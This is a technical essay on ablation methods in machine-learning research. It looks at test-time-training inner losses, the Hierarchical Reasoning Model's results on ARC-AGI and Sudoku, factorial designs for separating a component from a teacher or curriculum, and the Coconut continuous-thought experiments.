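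Descent: W ← W + η v kᵀ

Ascent: W ← W − η v kᵀ

Let S be the sum of all the η v kᵀ terms so far. A descent model that starts from W₀ produces P(W₀ + S)q. Now give the ascent model the starting matrix −W₀ and the output matrix −P:

(−P)(−W₀ − S)q = P(W₀ + S)q

The minus signs cancel, and the ascent model computes exactly what the descent model computed. For example, take single numbers W₀ = 1, S = 1, P = 3 and q = 1. Descent gives 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Ascent, with W₀ and P negated, gives −3 × (−1 − 1) = 6. The memory holds the same associations with the opposite sign, and the network reverses the sign when it reads them. The outer loop learns both W₀ and P, so it can find this solution.

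*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) proves the same result for memories with hidden layers, provided the last layer is a matrix with no bias term and the inner optimiser treats positive and negative gradients alike. Only the last layer's weights change sign, and the earlier layers' weights follow the same path as before. In a numerical check over 11 inner steps, the outputs of the two versions were identical.

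In the simplest case, the retraining experiment must give the ascent and descent designs the same average score. Outer training usually begins from random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive. With standard optimisers, training an ascent model from one set of starting weights then mirrors training a descent model from another, equally likely set. Any difference between individual runs is therefore seed noise. Published TTT models have further branches and scaling factors, so the symmetry may not be exact for them.

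Liu and colleagues knew that training could absorb the change of sign, and they present this as a strength of the linear-attention view. But it also means that the experiment is not evidence against storage. They point out that the inner loss rises under ascent, as if the memory were getting worse. In the mirrored model, however, f(k) has the opposite sign at every step, so the inner loss rises by exactly as much as it would have fallen under descent, and the memory holds the same information. The rising loss therefore doesn't show that the change of sign damaged the memory.

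Hu also inspected the image classifier's code and found that the ascent option reverses the updates in only one of the two fast-weight branches. The image result therefore does not show what happens when all of the inner loop's updates are reversed.

### Why a squared loss is different

Many TTT layers use a squared inner loss, ½‖f(k) − v‖², instead. For a single matrix, the descent step is:

W ← W + η v kᵀ − η (Wk) kᵀ

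The first added term writes the new value, as before. The second is a correction. It takes what the memory currently returns for this key, Wk, and erases part of it. Under ascent both terms change sign. If we again describe the ascent model by its mirror image, M = −W, its update is:

M ← M + η v kᵀ + η (Mk) kᵀ

The mirror restores the writing term but not the correction term, which now strengthens the old content instead of erasing it. Negating the key does not fix this, because the key appears twice in the correction term and the two sign changes cancel. The outer loop also cannot learn a negative step size if η is always between 0 and 1, as in Loo and colleagues' design.

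Suppose the key is 1, the value is 10, η is 0.5 and the memory starts at zero. Three descent steps give 5, 7.5 and 8.75, which approach 10. Three ascent steps give −5, −12.5 and −23.75. Reading these with the opposite sign gives 5, 12.5 and 23.75, which overshoot 10 and keep growing.

Hu tested this on a small classifier with a plain squared inner loss, training it from scratch with descent and with ascent, using three seeds. Each task had eight classes and 12 labelled examples. Descent reached 79.47 percent accuracy and ascent 70.38 percent, with a standard deviation between seeds of about half a point for each. Retraining therefore did not fully undo the effect of the reversal, although the ascent model still far exceeded the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. With so few examples per class, the memory writes to similar keys only once or twice, so the errors probably have little chance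 to grow. A factorial design would add the same pair of models with a dot-product loss, for which the algebra implies no gap.

Reversing the inner gradient in a finished model has a much larger effect. Hu did this with two released TTT language models, and perplexity rose from 12.77 to 2,596 in one and from 11.34 to 1,530 in the other. These increases show only that the finished models rely on descent.

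### Is the correction needed?

Researchers can also remove the correction and keep the writing. Training cannot reverse this by changing signs, because without the correction the update no longer depends on what the memory returns. *Modular TTT* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison by training language models with a squared loss and with a dot-product loss. The models' prediction losses were 3.0380 and 3.0383, respectively, at 160 million parameters, and 2.7949 and 2.7938 at 410 million. Five paired runs at each size also showed only a marginal difference, so the memory's ability to correct itself added almost nothing to average prediction in these models.

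The inner steps may be too small for the difference to show. Tang and colleagues got their best results by starting the step size η near 0.001. With a step that small, one correction in a simple memory erases about a thousandth of the old value, so the two update rules hardly differ until the same key has come up many times. The outer loop can raise η during training, but Hu measured typical values of only about 0.001 to 0.04 for the equivalent quantity in the released models.

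You also can't reliably tell what the layer computes from the name of its loss. The released models that Hu studied use a squared loss but normalise the memory's output before comparing it with the target. At initialisation, this normalisation cancels almost all of the update's direct contribution from the current prediction, though training restores some of it. When Hu removed this contribution from finished models and kept each update the same size, perplexity rose by 2.8 to 2.9 percent. Freezing the fast weights altogether more than quadrupled perplexity. Both results are also post hoc.

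*DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) retrained a language model after a more drastic change. Normally the layer calculates each inner gradient from the current fast weights. In the altered version, it always used the starting weights, so no update depended on what the memory already held. Average accuracy on three retrieval tests rose from 28.25 to 37.87 percent, but the whole rise came from one test, where accuracy went from 44.85 to 90.85 percent. On the other two it fell, from 28.10 to 15.80 and from 11.80 to 6.95. Making updates depend on the stored contents therefore seems to help with some kinds of retrieval and hurt with others.

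Li and colleagues then gave each layer of the memory its own error-correcting update, and the average rose to 50.47 percent. This is evidence that error correction helps, but the new design also updates the memory after every token, while the earlier designs updated it every 512 tokens.

Other results that favour richer memories have the same limitation. Loo and colleagues report that their two-layer memory with a squared loss had lower perplexity and better recall than two well-known models with linear memories, at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. But they compared whole designs, so their results support the design more than any particular account of why it works. Tang and colleagues found that deeper memories did worse than shallow ones. One possible reason for the difference is that Loo and colleagues' method comes closer to updating the memory token by token, while Tang and colleagues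 worked in chunks of 256 tokens.

### Choosing an alteration that training cannot reverse

Before retraining an altered model, researchers should work out whether it could learn parameters that compute what the original computed. If so, a surviving gain is not evidence against the mechanism, because training may have rebuilt it. Fixed alterations are the easiest to undo, since a network can learn to cancel a constant shift, a reversed sign or a fixed reordering of its inputs. Fan and colleagues' language models similarly adapted to a router frozen at random values, but not to one that changed at every training step.

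Random changes that the network cannot predict are safer. For a TTT layer, researchers could pair each key with the value of a randomly chosen token from the same text and draw new pairs every time. The fast weights would still receive the same keys and values and take the same number of steps, but they could not learn which value belonged to which key. If models trained this way did as well as normal ones, that would be evidence against the storage account.

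Another safe option is to change the training procedure in a way that no weights can make up for. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) does this with looped language models in which later passes through the layers can read keys and values stored by the first pass. The paper claims that this shared memory helps partly because it gives the final error a direct route back to the first pass during training. To test this, the researchers blocked the training signal along that route and retrained the model. The forward computation stayed the same, so the model could still read the stored keys and values. Perplexity rose at both model sizes and every number of passes tested, and models with many passes often failed to train.

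The lost gain shows that the route matters, but the alteration both removed a shortcut and stopped the first pass from learning directly which keys and values would be useful to later passes. A shared memory might work badly because the first pass was poorly trained to write to it, even if the length of the route made no difference.

Researchers can check a suspected loophole without training a new model. They copy the weights of a trained normal model into the altered version, make the changes they suspect would cancel the alteration, and compare the two models' outputs on the same inputs. If the outputs match, they need a different alteration.

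## What made the Hierarchical Reasoning Model work?

In June 2025, researchers at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network that solved puzzles on which much larger language models did badly. They credited its success to a hierarchical design inspired by the brain. Over the next sixteen months, several groups retrained it without the hierarchy, or built simpler models that lacked it, and kept most of the gain.

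The model's best-known results come from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each task shows two or three pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 40.3 percent, often quoted as 41, for a model with 27 million parameters trained on about 1,000 tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, scored 34.5 percent.

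### Two modules inside an outer loop

HRM has two modules, each a four-layer Transformer. Each module has a state, a set of numbers that it updates as it works. The fast module, L, updates its state at every step. The slow module, H, updates only after L has taken several steps:

L state ← f_L(L state, H state, puzzle)

H state ← f_H(H state, L state)

In the puzzle experiments, L takes two steps, then H takes one, and this cycle runs twice. The six steps (LLHLLH) use four layers each, for a total of 24 layers of computation. Wang and colleagues describe H as doing slow, abstract planning and L as doing rapid, detailed computation.

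The two modules run inside an outer loop of up to 16 rounds. After each LLHLLH round, the model reads an answer from the H state, then starts the next round from the current states of both modules. In training, every round has its own loss and weight update, and the error signal does not travel back into earlier rounds. A small extra output estimates whether to halt or continue.

The model trains on one example pair at a time, together with a puzzle identifier, which is a learned list of numbers that identifies the task. It never receives a task's example pairs alongside the test grid. The researchers also turn each task into about 1,000 variants by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. At test time the model produces an answer for each variant, a program reverses the changes, and the two most common answers become the model's two attempts.

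### The brain-like explanation

An ordinary Transformer of the same size scored 21.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1. Wang and colleagues reported "more than a twofold performance improvement" from replacing it with the hierarchical design and adding learned halting. They argued that an ordinary recurrent network soon settles into a state that barely changes, after which further steps achieve nothing. In HRM, each update of H gives L a new context and restarts its computation.

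They supported the analogy with the brain by measuring how many independent directions each module's activity uses:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the activity along one direction. The ratio is 50 if the activity spreads evenly over 50 directions, and 1 if it all lies along one. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was 89.95 for H and 30.22 for L. In an untrained copy, the ratios were nearly equal, at 40.75 for H and 42.09 for L. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have larger ratios than lower ones.

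The untrained copy, a useful control, shows that the difference arises in training, but not that the model needs it to solve puzzles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and leave the causal question to future work. They published no ablation that removed the hierarchy and kept everything else the same.

### ARC Prize's experiments

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first checked the headline score on 100 hidden tasks, where HRM reached 32 percent. The hidden tasks may differ in difficulty from the public ones, and with only 100 of them the margin of error is about 9 points either way. ARC Prize called the score impressive for such a small model and did not see the collapse that overfitting to the public tasks would have produced. On the harder ARC-AGI-2,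 HRM scored 2 percent.

Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI company Ndea, then led a series of ablations on the public tasks.

| Change | New training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Transformer with equal parameters replaces both modules | Yes | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two outer rounds instead of one | Yes | 13 points higher |
| 16 rounds in training but one at test time | Only the test differs from normal HRM | Over 15 points above a model trained with one round |
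| A fixed 16 rounds instead of learned halting | Yes | Within a few points, with halting ahead |
| Training on the 400 evaluation tasks alone | Yes | 31 percent instead of 41 |
| 300 variants of each task instead of 1,000 | Yes | Nearly the same |
| Fewer variants in the final vote | No | A smaller loss than from training on fewer variants |

ARC Prize does not report the number of seeds or the spread between runs. This omission matters little for the largest effects, but it matters a lot for the effect of the hierarchy, which is smaller.

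*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives more exact figures for ARC Prize's two main comparisons. These figures nearly complete a factorial design that varies the architecture and the outer loop. The figure for the Transformer with one round is an approximation based on ARC Prize's remark that the two architectures performed about equally in that setting.

| | One outer round | Many outer rounds |
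|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | about 19% | 35.7% |
| HRM | 19% | 39.0% |

The outer loop adds about 17 points to the plain Transformer and 20 to HRM. The hierarchy makes roughly no difference without the loop and adds 3.3 points with it. The original baseline scored 21.0 percent, close to the one-round scores, so it probably had no outer loop, and most of the twofold improvement came from adding one.

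The 3.3-point difference is about 13 of the 400 tasks, and without repeated runs we can't tell whether it would persist with a different random seed. Even if it is real, the hierarchy may not be the cause. ARC Prize did not tune the Transformer's settings, and the two models had the same number of parameters but did different amounts of computation. HRM's two four-layer modules have as many weights as an eight-layer Transformer, but HRM performs 24 layers of computation per round. ARC Prize suggests that the extra computation may explain part of the gap.

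One of its results is mild evidence for the hierarchy. Using more or fewer than two H or L steps lowered the score. With only one L step per cycle, the modules update equally often, but the number of module calls in a round also falls from six to four, so the lower score may have come from doing less computation.

### Models without the hierarchy

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on Sudoku. They removed H, gave L eight layers instead of four, and trained the new model with the outer loop. It did as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. The baseline in the original HRM paper was also an eight-layer Transformer, but it solved no hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 of them. Because the two models have similar layers, the outer loop is the most likely reason for the difference.

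Jolicoeur-Martineau built a smaller model, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two four-layer modules with one two-layer network. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's plainer account of the two states, the H state is the model's current answer, since decoding it gives a filled-in grid, and the L state holds the working that leads to the next answer.

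TRM is still hierarchical in the sense that it has two states and updates the working state six times for every update of the answer state. But it drops HRM's separate modules and biological justification. It is also trained differently, so the two models' scores alone can't show which change helped. Ablations on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with 1,000 training examples, give a better idea of which did.

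| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the answer and the working | 82.4% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| Error signal passes through only the last two steps, as in HRM | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

Using separate networks lowered accuracy, but it also doubled the parameters from 5 to 10 million, and larger models tended to overfit on so little data. The largest effect came from how far the error signal passes back during training. In HRM it passes back through only the last step of each module, a shortcut that the HRM paper justifies with a theorem about networks that have settled into a stable state. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM takes too few steps to settle, and in TRM lets the signal pass back through a full cycle of seven steps. Restoring HRM's shortcut in TRM lowered accuracy by 31 points, almost to HRM's level. Each result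 is a single score with no spread between seeds, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

The 15-point loss from using one state suggests that the second state is useful. But a later model, described in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026), matches TRM on Sudoku with only one state. Each of its inner steps can also read the state from which the current round began, and the model does much worse without those connections. The second state may therefore help simply by keeping earlier information available, which does not require planning.

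The random network of Mohamud and Ravanelli, from October 2026, has only two layers, a single state and no fixed order of computation. It scored 47.38 percent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with published scores of 44.6 for TRM and 40.3 for HRM. A model can therefore score at this level without a fixed alternation between slow and fast steps. The comparison is weaker evidence that random order is better, because the model also trained with up to 32 outer rounds instead of 16, and the reported spread of 0.25 points comes from repeated tests of one trained model.

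In a cleaner comparison on Sudoku-Extreme, Mohamud and Ravanelli kept all of TRM and randomised only the order of its two layers. Accuracy rose from 87.63 to 89.17 percent. They also trained single-layer models, which did slightly worse than two-layer ones, but they note that the second layer adds parameters as well as a choice of order.

By January 2026, other researchers were treating the role of HRM's two modules as settled. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) leaves the modules out of its description of HRM, explaining that ablations had shown they were not the core factor.

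### The case for two modules

The strongest evidence for the design comes from language rather than puzzles. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter language model whose modules run in the order LLLHLLLH. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, had worked on the original HRM. One control was a looped Transformer that applied a single stack of layers four times, with the same number of parameters, amount of computation and amount of training text. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, HRM-Text scored 82.2 and the looped Transformer 76.2. A deeper, plain Transformer with 3 billion parameters and the same training computation scored 77.0.

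This control is better matched than ARC Prize's Transformer, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Each result comes from a single trained model, but a 6-point gap would be large for seed noise if both models were tuned equally carefully. The comparison replaces the two modules, the two states and the uneven schedule all at once, so it cannot show that H does the planning.

*HRM-Text* also tested a version in which both modules share weights, as in TRM. At 0.6 billion parameters, this version scored 79.9 on DROP, compared with 78.1 for the version with separate modules, but it used twice as much computation. A billion-parameter model with separate modules that used as much computation as the shared version scored 82.2. Separate modules therefore seem to be a good use of computation in large language models, though the extra weights can hurt performance on tiny puzzle datasets.

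In *Mimir*, another group, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), describe a larger model with the same design, which has 1.78 billion parameters and was trained for English and Danish. They changed the order of module calls in the finished first version without retraining it. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Order of module calls | GSM8K | MMLU |
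|---|---|---|
| LLLHLLLH (as trained) | 86.7% | 59.1% |
| LLLLHLLLLH | 84.8% | 58.7% |
| LLHLLH | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| LHLH | 46.6% | 38.6% |
| LLLH | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| LLLHLLLHLLLH | 0.5% | 52.4% |

The number of L steps can vary a little without much harm, but removing or adding an H cycle ruins the model's performance on mathematics. The amount of computation does not explain this, because LHLH and LLLH both make four calls and only LLLH fails completely. The two modules have different functions in this model.

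That result comes from a post-hoc test. Mimir was always trained with two H cycles, so its output layers learned to use the second cycle's output. A model trained with one cycle or three might do just as well. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues say their test shows that the model is specialised to its training schedule, not that two cycles are intrinsically necessary. Testing whether they are necessary would require training models on the other schedules from scratch.

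### Does the outer loop refine answers?

ARC Prize calls the outer loop a refinement process. This is a mechanism claim, because it suggests that the model makes a rough attempt and then improves it. On ARC-AGI-1, most of the loop's gain seems to come from using it in training, not from revising answers at test time. ARC Prize compared two models that each ran one round on the test puzzles, so neither could revise its answer. The model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than the model trained with one. The loop's full effect is about 20 points, which leaves at most about 5 for later rounds at test time.

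Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found the same pattern in a released TRM checkpoint. They read out an answer after each recursion step. Accuracy was 38.25 percent after the first step, which is 94.4 percent of the final score, and 40.50 percent after the fourth. Running more than the four steps used in training did not improve it further. Because this test used one finished model, it cannot show how well a model trained with one step would do, and ARC Prize's results from retraining HRM suggest that such a model would do much worse. A Random Recursive Model trained with 32 rounds also lost little accuracy when run with only two at test time, scoring 45.79 percent, within 1.6 points of its full score.

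Extra steps at test time help more on Sudoku and mazes than on ARC. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked five architectures' answers over 16 rounds. HRM and two recurrent Transformers steadily corrected wrong cells, while a plain Transformer and an older kind of recurrent network stayed above 30 mistakes. Mohamud and Ravanelli raised accuracy on hard mazes from 82.90 to 87.07 percent by running a trained model for 24 steps instead of 16. The original HRM paper had also found that more rounds at test time helped on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC, and suggested that ARC solutions need only a few transformations.

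Ge and Liao conclude that iterative refinement produces the gains that people had credited to hierarchy. This fits the Sudoku evidence well but needs qualifying for ARC, where the loop mainly changes what the network learns. Wang and colleagues had suggested one way this could happen, with a loss at every round acting as regularisation, which discourages the network from memorising its training examples. Consistent with this, the randomly ordered model memorised the Sudoku training puzzles and did badly on new ones when it trained without these losses. On mazes, however, the same kind of model did well without them, so the explanation may not hold for every task.

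### What learned halting contributes

Wang and colleagues compared learned halting to the human ability to think quickly about easy problems and slowly about hard ones. On Sudoku, they found that it saved a lot of computation and left accuracy about the same, so they mainly claimed that it improved efficiency. ARC Prize found that learned halting scored a few points higher than a fixed 16 rounds, but didn't report seeds for its runs.

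Such a gain could hardly come from giving hard test puzzles more time, because the released code almost always runs every test puzzle for the maximum number of rounds. Ge and colleagues changed the code to let the model also stop early during testing, but they got the best results by ignoring the halting signal and running all the rounds. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* similarly found in 2018 that fixed repetition did at least as well as learned halting on simpler tasks.

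Halting may still help during training because it lets the model train on many more puzzles in the same number of steps. On Sudoku-Extreme, it cuts the average number of rounds spent on a puzzle before moving on from 16 to below two. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed halting from TRM, accuracy on new puzzles dropped significantly, probably because the model spent too long on the same examples, but simplifying the halting rule made no significant difference.

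A fixed 16 rounds is a poor control for testing whether the model benefits from spending more rounds on harder puzzles, because it also changes how many puzzles the model trains on. A better control would stop each training puzzle after a random number of rounds, drawn from the distribution that learned halting produces. The model would then train on as many puzzles as it does with learned halting, but the number of rounds per puzzle would not depend on difficulty.

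### Rules stored under puzzle identifiers

ARC-AGI is supposed to test whether a solver can infer a new rule from a few examples. HRM does this inference during training. Its normal training set contains the example pairs from all 400 evaluation tasks, along with 560 other tasks. The model never trains on the answers to the test grids, so this isn't cheating, but someone must retrain it before it can attempt a new task.

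When ARC Prize removed the 560 other tasks from training, the score fell only from 41 to 31 percent. Most of the performance therefore comes from learning the evaluation tasks' own examples, and at most 10 points come from what the model learned on other tasks. ARC Prize compares this with an earlier method by Liao and Gu, which trains on each task separately and scores 21 percent. ARC Prize speculates that HRM would score about the same if it also trained on one task at a time, but did not test this.

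Roye-Azar and colleagues gave the TRM checkpoint blank or random puzzle identifiers and left the grids unchanged. Accuracy fell from 40 percent to zero, because the model can select the right rule only through the identifier. This is the right test of how the finished model works, but it gives little evidence about whether a model could learn to read the example pairs directly. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had trained earlier versions to do so. Those versions worked well on larger datasets of similar puzzles, but identifiers worked much better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison.

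Augmentation also accounts for a large share of the score. HRM came within about 4 points of its best result with only 30 variants of each task, and 300 gave nearly the full benefit. ARC Prize found that the variants matter more in training than in the final vote. Voting still raised the TRM checkpoint's score from 29.25 percent with one attempt at the original grid to 40.00 percent with a vote over 1,000 variants. That 10.75-point gain is about three times the difference ARC Prize found between HRM and a plain Transformer.

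## Did the gain come from a teacher or a training curriculum?

Most of HRM's gain came from how its developers trained it, although they had credited its two modules. Researchers can make the same mistake when they add a new component together with a teacher or a curriculum (a planned order in which training tasks or formats change), because either can help a plain model too. A teacher can show a network how plausible each wrong answer is, while ordinary training data gives only the right answer. A curriculum lets the network learn an easy form of the task before a hard one. If the baseline was trained with neither, the gain G combines their effects with the component's.

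Deleting the component often removes its teacher or curriculum too, so researchers have to give the plain model the same help.

### Crossing the component with the teacher

Suppose the memory team's full system, with both the module and a teacher, averages 72, and the plain model with neither averages 70. These two averages cannot show how much of the gain belongs to the module. To find out, the team needs a two-by-two factorial design, which means also training the module without the teacher and the plain model with the teacher, over several seeds. It then calculates:

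Module's main effect = ½ × [(module only − neither) + (both − teacher only)]

Teacher's main effect = ½ × [(teacher only − neither) + (both − module only)]

Interaction = (both − teacher only) − (module only − neither)

The module's main effect is the average of what it adds with and without the teacher. The interaction is how much more it adds with the teacher than without it.

| Explanation | Neither | Module only | Teacher only | Both | Module's main effect | Teacher's main effect | Interaction |
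|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the teacher | 70.0 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Mostly the module | 70.0 | 71.8 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Each adds a point | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| They work only together | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Either one is enough | 70.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A paper that compares only the full system with the plain model would report 72 against 70 in all five cases. The main effects identify the two cases where one factor accounts for most of the gain. The other three have identical main effects and differ only in the interaction. When the interaction is large, the team should report what the module adds with and without the teacher, because the module's average effect matches neither. For example, if either the module or the teacher is enough to produce the full gain,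 a group that already has a teacher gains nothing from building the module.

The interaction is harder to measure than the main effects. With five runs of each version and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 95 percent interval is about ±0.47 for a main effect and ±0.95 for the interaction. The team could detect an interaction of 2 points but would probably miss one of half a point.

### Coconut and its curriculum

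Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, a practice called chain of thought. To write a token, the model computes a hidden state (a list of numbers), uses it to choose the token, and then takes that token as its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model skips choosing a token and feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input. It does this several times before it returns to writing. The fed-back states are called continuous thoughts.

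A model doesn't learn to do this from questions and answers alone. Coconut uses a curriculum that begins with written reasoning and replaces it one step at a time:

- Stage 0: question, step 1, step 2, step 3, answer
- Stage 1: question, thought, step 2, step 3, answer
- Stage 2: question, thought, thought, step 3, answer
- Stage 3: question, thought, thought, thought, answer

The loss covers only the remaining text, so training requires a thought only to help the model predict what comes later, not to reproduce the step it replaced.

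Coconut's inventors argued that continuous thoughts let the model search. A hidden state might represent several paths at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. The model could then explore a graph breadth-first, considering every point one link away, then every point two links away, and so on. But gradually removing written steps during training might improve the model even if its hidden states were never fed back as input.

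Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested this with a control called pause-as-thought. It keeps the same curriculum and the same positions for thoughts, but fills each position with a learned vector that does not depend on the question. The network still does some computing at these positions but cannot feed the result back into its first layer.

The researchers trained separate models, based on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, for ProsQA and GSM8K. ProsQA is a graph task that describes a network of categories in sentences and asks which of two categories something belongs to. GSM8K is an arithmetic task. The researchers also removed the thoughts from the models at test time.

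| Model | Graph problems | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On graph problems, Coconut beat written reasoning by 19 points, and the pause-as-thought control gained 16.4 of those points without any feedback. Feedback could explain the remaining 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test questions, but even that is doubtful because Coconut trained with batches of 256 examples and the control with batches of 128. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-1B, a model about ten times as large, the control scored 99.8 percent and Coconut 99.6. Scores this close to 100 percent leave little room for a difference,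 but they don't support the claim that feedback helps.

On arithmetic, Coconut beat the control by 9.3 points with GPT-2 and by 6.4 points with Llama (33.2 against 26.8 percent). The batch sizes and learning rates matched, and both gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The feedback appears to help with arithmetic, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the published intervals do not cover variation between training seeds. Continuous thoughts still did not beat written ones, which scored 41.9 percent with GPT-2 and 53.3 percent with Llama.

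The arithmetic result doesn't show how the feedback helps. It could carry intermediate results forward, or it could give the model more sequential computation, because every thought sends information through all the layers again. If extra sequential computation were enough, longer chains of thoughts should help further. But *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained Coconut with between 6 and 21 thoughts, and its accuracy stayed between 31.3 and 33.5 percent.

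### Changing the curriculum and keeping the feedback

Aswal and colleagues also trained a version of Coconut that keeps the feedback but follows the curriculum less strictly, with 30 percent of training steps using a stage other than the current one. With GPT-2, this lowered arithmetic accuracy from 35.7 to 30.8 percent. With Llama, it raised accuracy from 33.2 to 51.7 percent, almost three times the 6.4-point difference between Coconut and the control. Someone comparing two latent reasoning methods with different curricula could easily mistake an effect this large for an effect of the method.

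None of the Coconut models has feedback without a staged curriculum, so these experiments don't complete a two-by-two design. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) includes all four combinations for a related method, whose curriculum gives the model harder problems once it has mastered the current level. Its controls are a model with continuous thoughts that trains at full difficulty from the start, a model that follows the curriculum without thoughts, and a model with neither. A plain model can follow this curriculum directly because it changes the problems, not the format of the reasoning. Coconut's curriculum replaces written reasoning steps with continuous thoughts, so its control needs pause tokens in their place.

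CODI raises the same problem with a teacher in place of the curriculum. It also feeds hidden states back, but according to *CODI* (2025), it trains one network in two roles with a combined loss:

L = αL_teacher + βL_student + γL_KD

The network learns to write out its reasoning as the teacher and to answer after continuous thoughts as the student. The last term pulls the student's hidden state at one key token towards the teacher's. The weights of the terms are α, β and γ.

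CODI beat pause-as-thought on arithmetic by 15.4 points, but the control had no teacher, so this gap is weak evidence that the continuous thoughts helped. A fair control would replace the student's continuous thoughts with pause tokens and keep all three losses. Aswal and colleagues did not train one. On graph problems, CODI had feedback and a teacher but no staged curriculum, and it scored 80.0 percent, about the same as written reasoning. Pause-as-thought scored 95.4 percent with the curriculum and no feedback. The two recipes also differ in other ways, but these results are consistent with the curriculum producing most of Coconut's gain on graphs.

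### Search-like patterns without the feedback

The evidence for search came from interrupting Coconut after a few thoughts, making it write the next word of a reasoning step, and recording the probability of each category it could name. With more thoughts, the probability concentrated on categories that lead to the answer, as one would expect if the model were exploring paths and discarding the bad ones.

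Aswal and colleagues ran this measurement on their controls too. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the most probable category led to the answer.

| Thoughts before the interruption | Coconut | Pause-as-thought | Coconut, mixed curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.2% | 71.6% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 70.9% |

Pause-as-thought produced the same rising pattern without any feedback. With the mixed curriculum, the pattern reversed, although that model still solved 96.0 percent of the problems. So the pattern depends on the curriculum, and a model can do well without the rising pattern. These results don't rule out search in Coconut, since both models might search within their ordinary layers, but that search would not depend on continuous thoughts.

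The claim that CODI's thoughts work as a scratchpad holds up no better. It was based on researchers converting the thoughts into words and finding the intermediate results of a sum. In GPT-2, this worked for 41.5 percent of CODI's thoughts on average and for 62.1 percent of the control's. But the control was the least accurate of all the models Aswal and colleagues trained on arithmetic, so having readable intermediate results did not mean that it could use them well.

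### Removing the thoughts at test time

With its thoughts removed after training, Coconut answered one fewer of 500 graph problems correctly, while its arithmetic accuracy fell from 35.7 to 7.7 percent. This agrees with the retrained comparison, but it is weaker evidence about what the feedback contributes because the model was not retrained without the thoughts.

The accuracy drop from removing the thoughts could be misleading, as the Llama models show. Removing them cut Coconut's arithmetic accuracy by 21.2 points, from 33.2 to 12.1 percent (differences are calculated before rounding). The control has no feedback, yet removing its pause tokens cut accuracy by 22.8 points, from 26.8 to 3.9 percent. A large drop therefore shows that the model needs something in those positions, but that could just be extra room to compute.

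With the mixed curriculum, removing the thoughts from GPT-2 raised arithmetic accuracy from 30.8 to 39.1 percent, close to the 41.9 percent for written steps. The mixed curriculum kept returning to other stages, so perhaps the model goes back to writing out its reasoning without the thoughts.

### Graphs and arithmetic, or two options and open answers?

The results so far suggest that feedback matters for arithmetic and hardly at all for graphs. But the two tasks also differ in answer format, since ProsQA gives two options and GSM8K requires a number.

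Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, separated the effect of the subject from that of the answer format by training Coconut on two versions of the same GSM8K problems. One version offered two answers to choose from, and the other required the model to produce the number. During training, the researchers repeatedly replaced all the thoughts with noise and counted how many answers changed. As training went on, the model's answers became more sensitive to the noise in the open-ended version but less sensitive in the two-option version, as on ProsQA. Both versions tested arithmetic, so the answer format seems to be at least part of the reason thoughts matter in one task and not in another.

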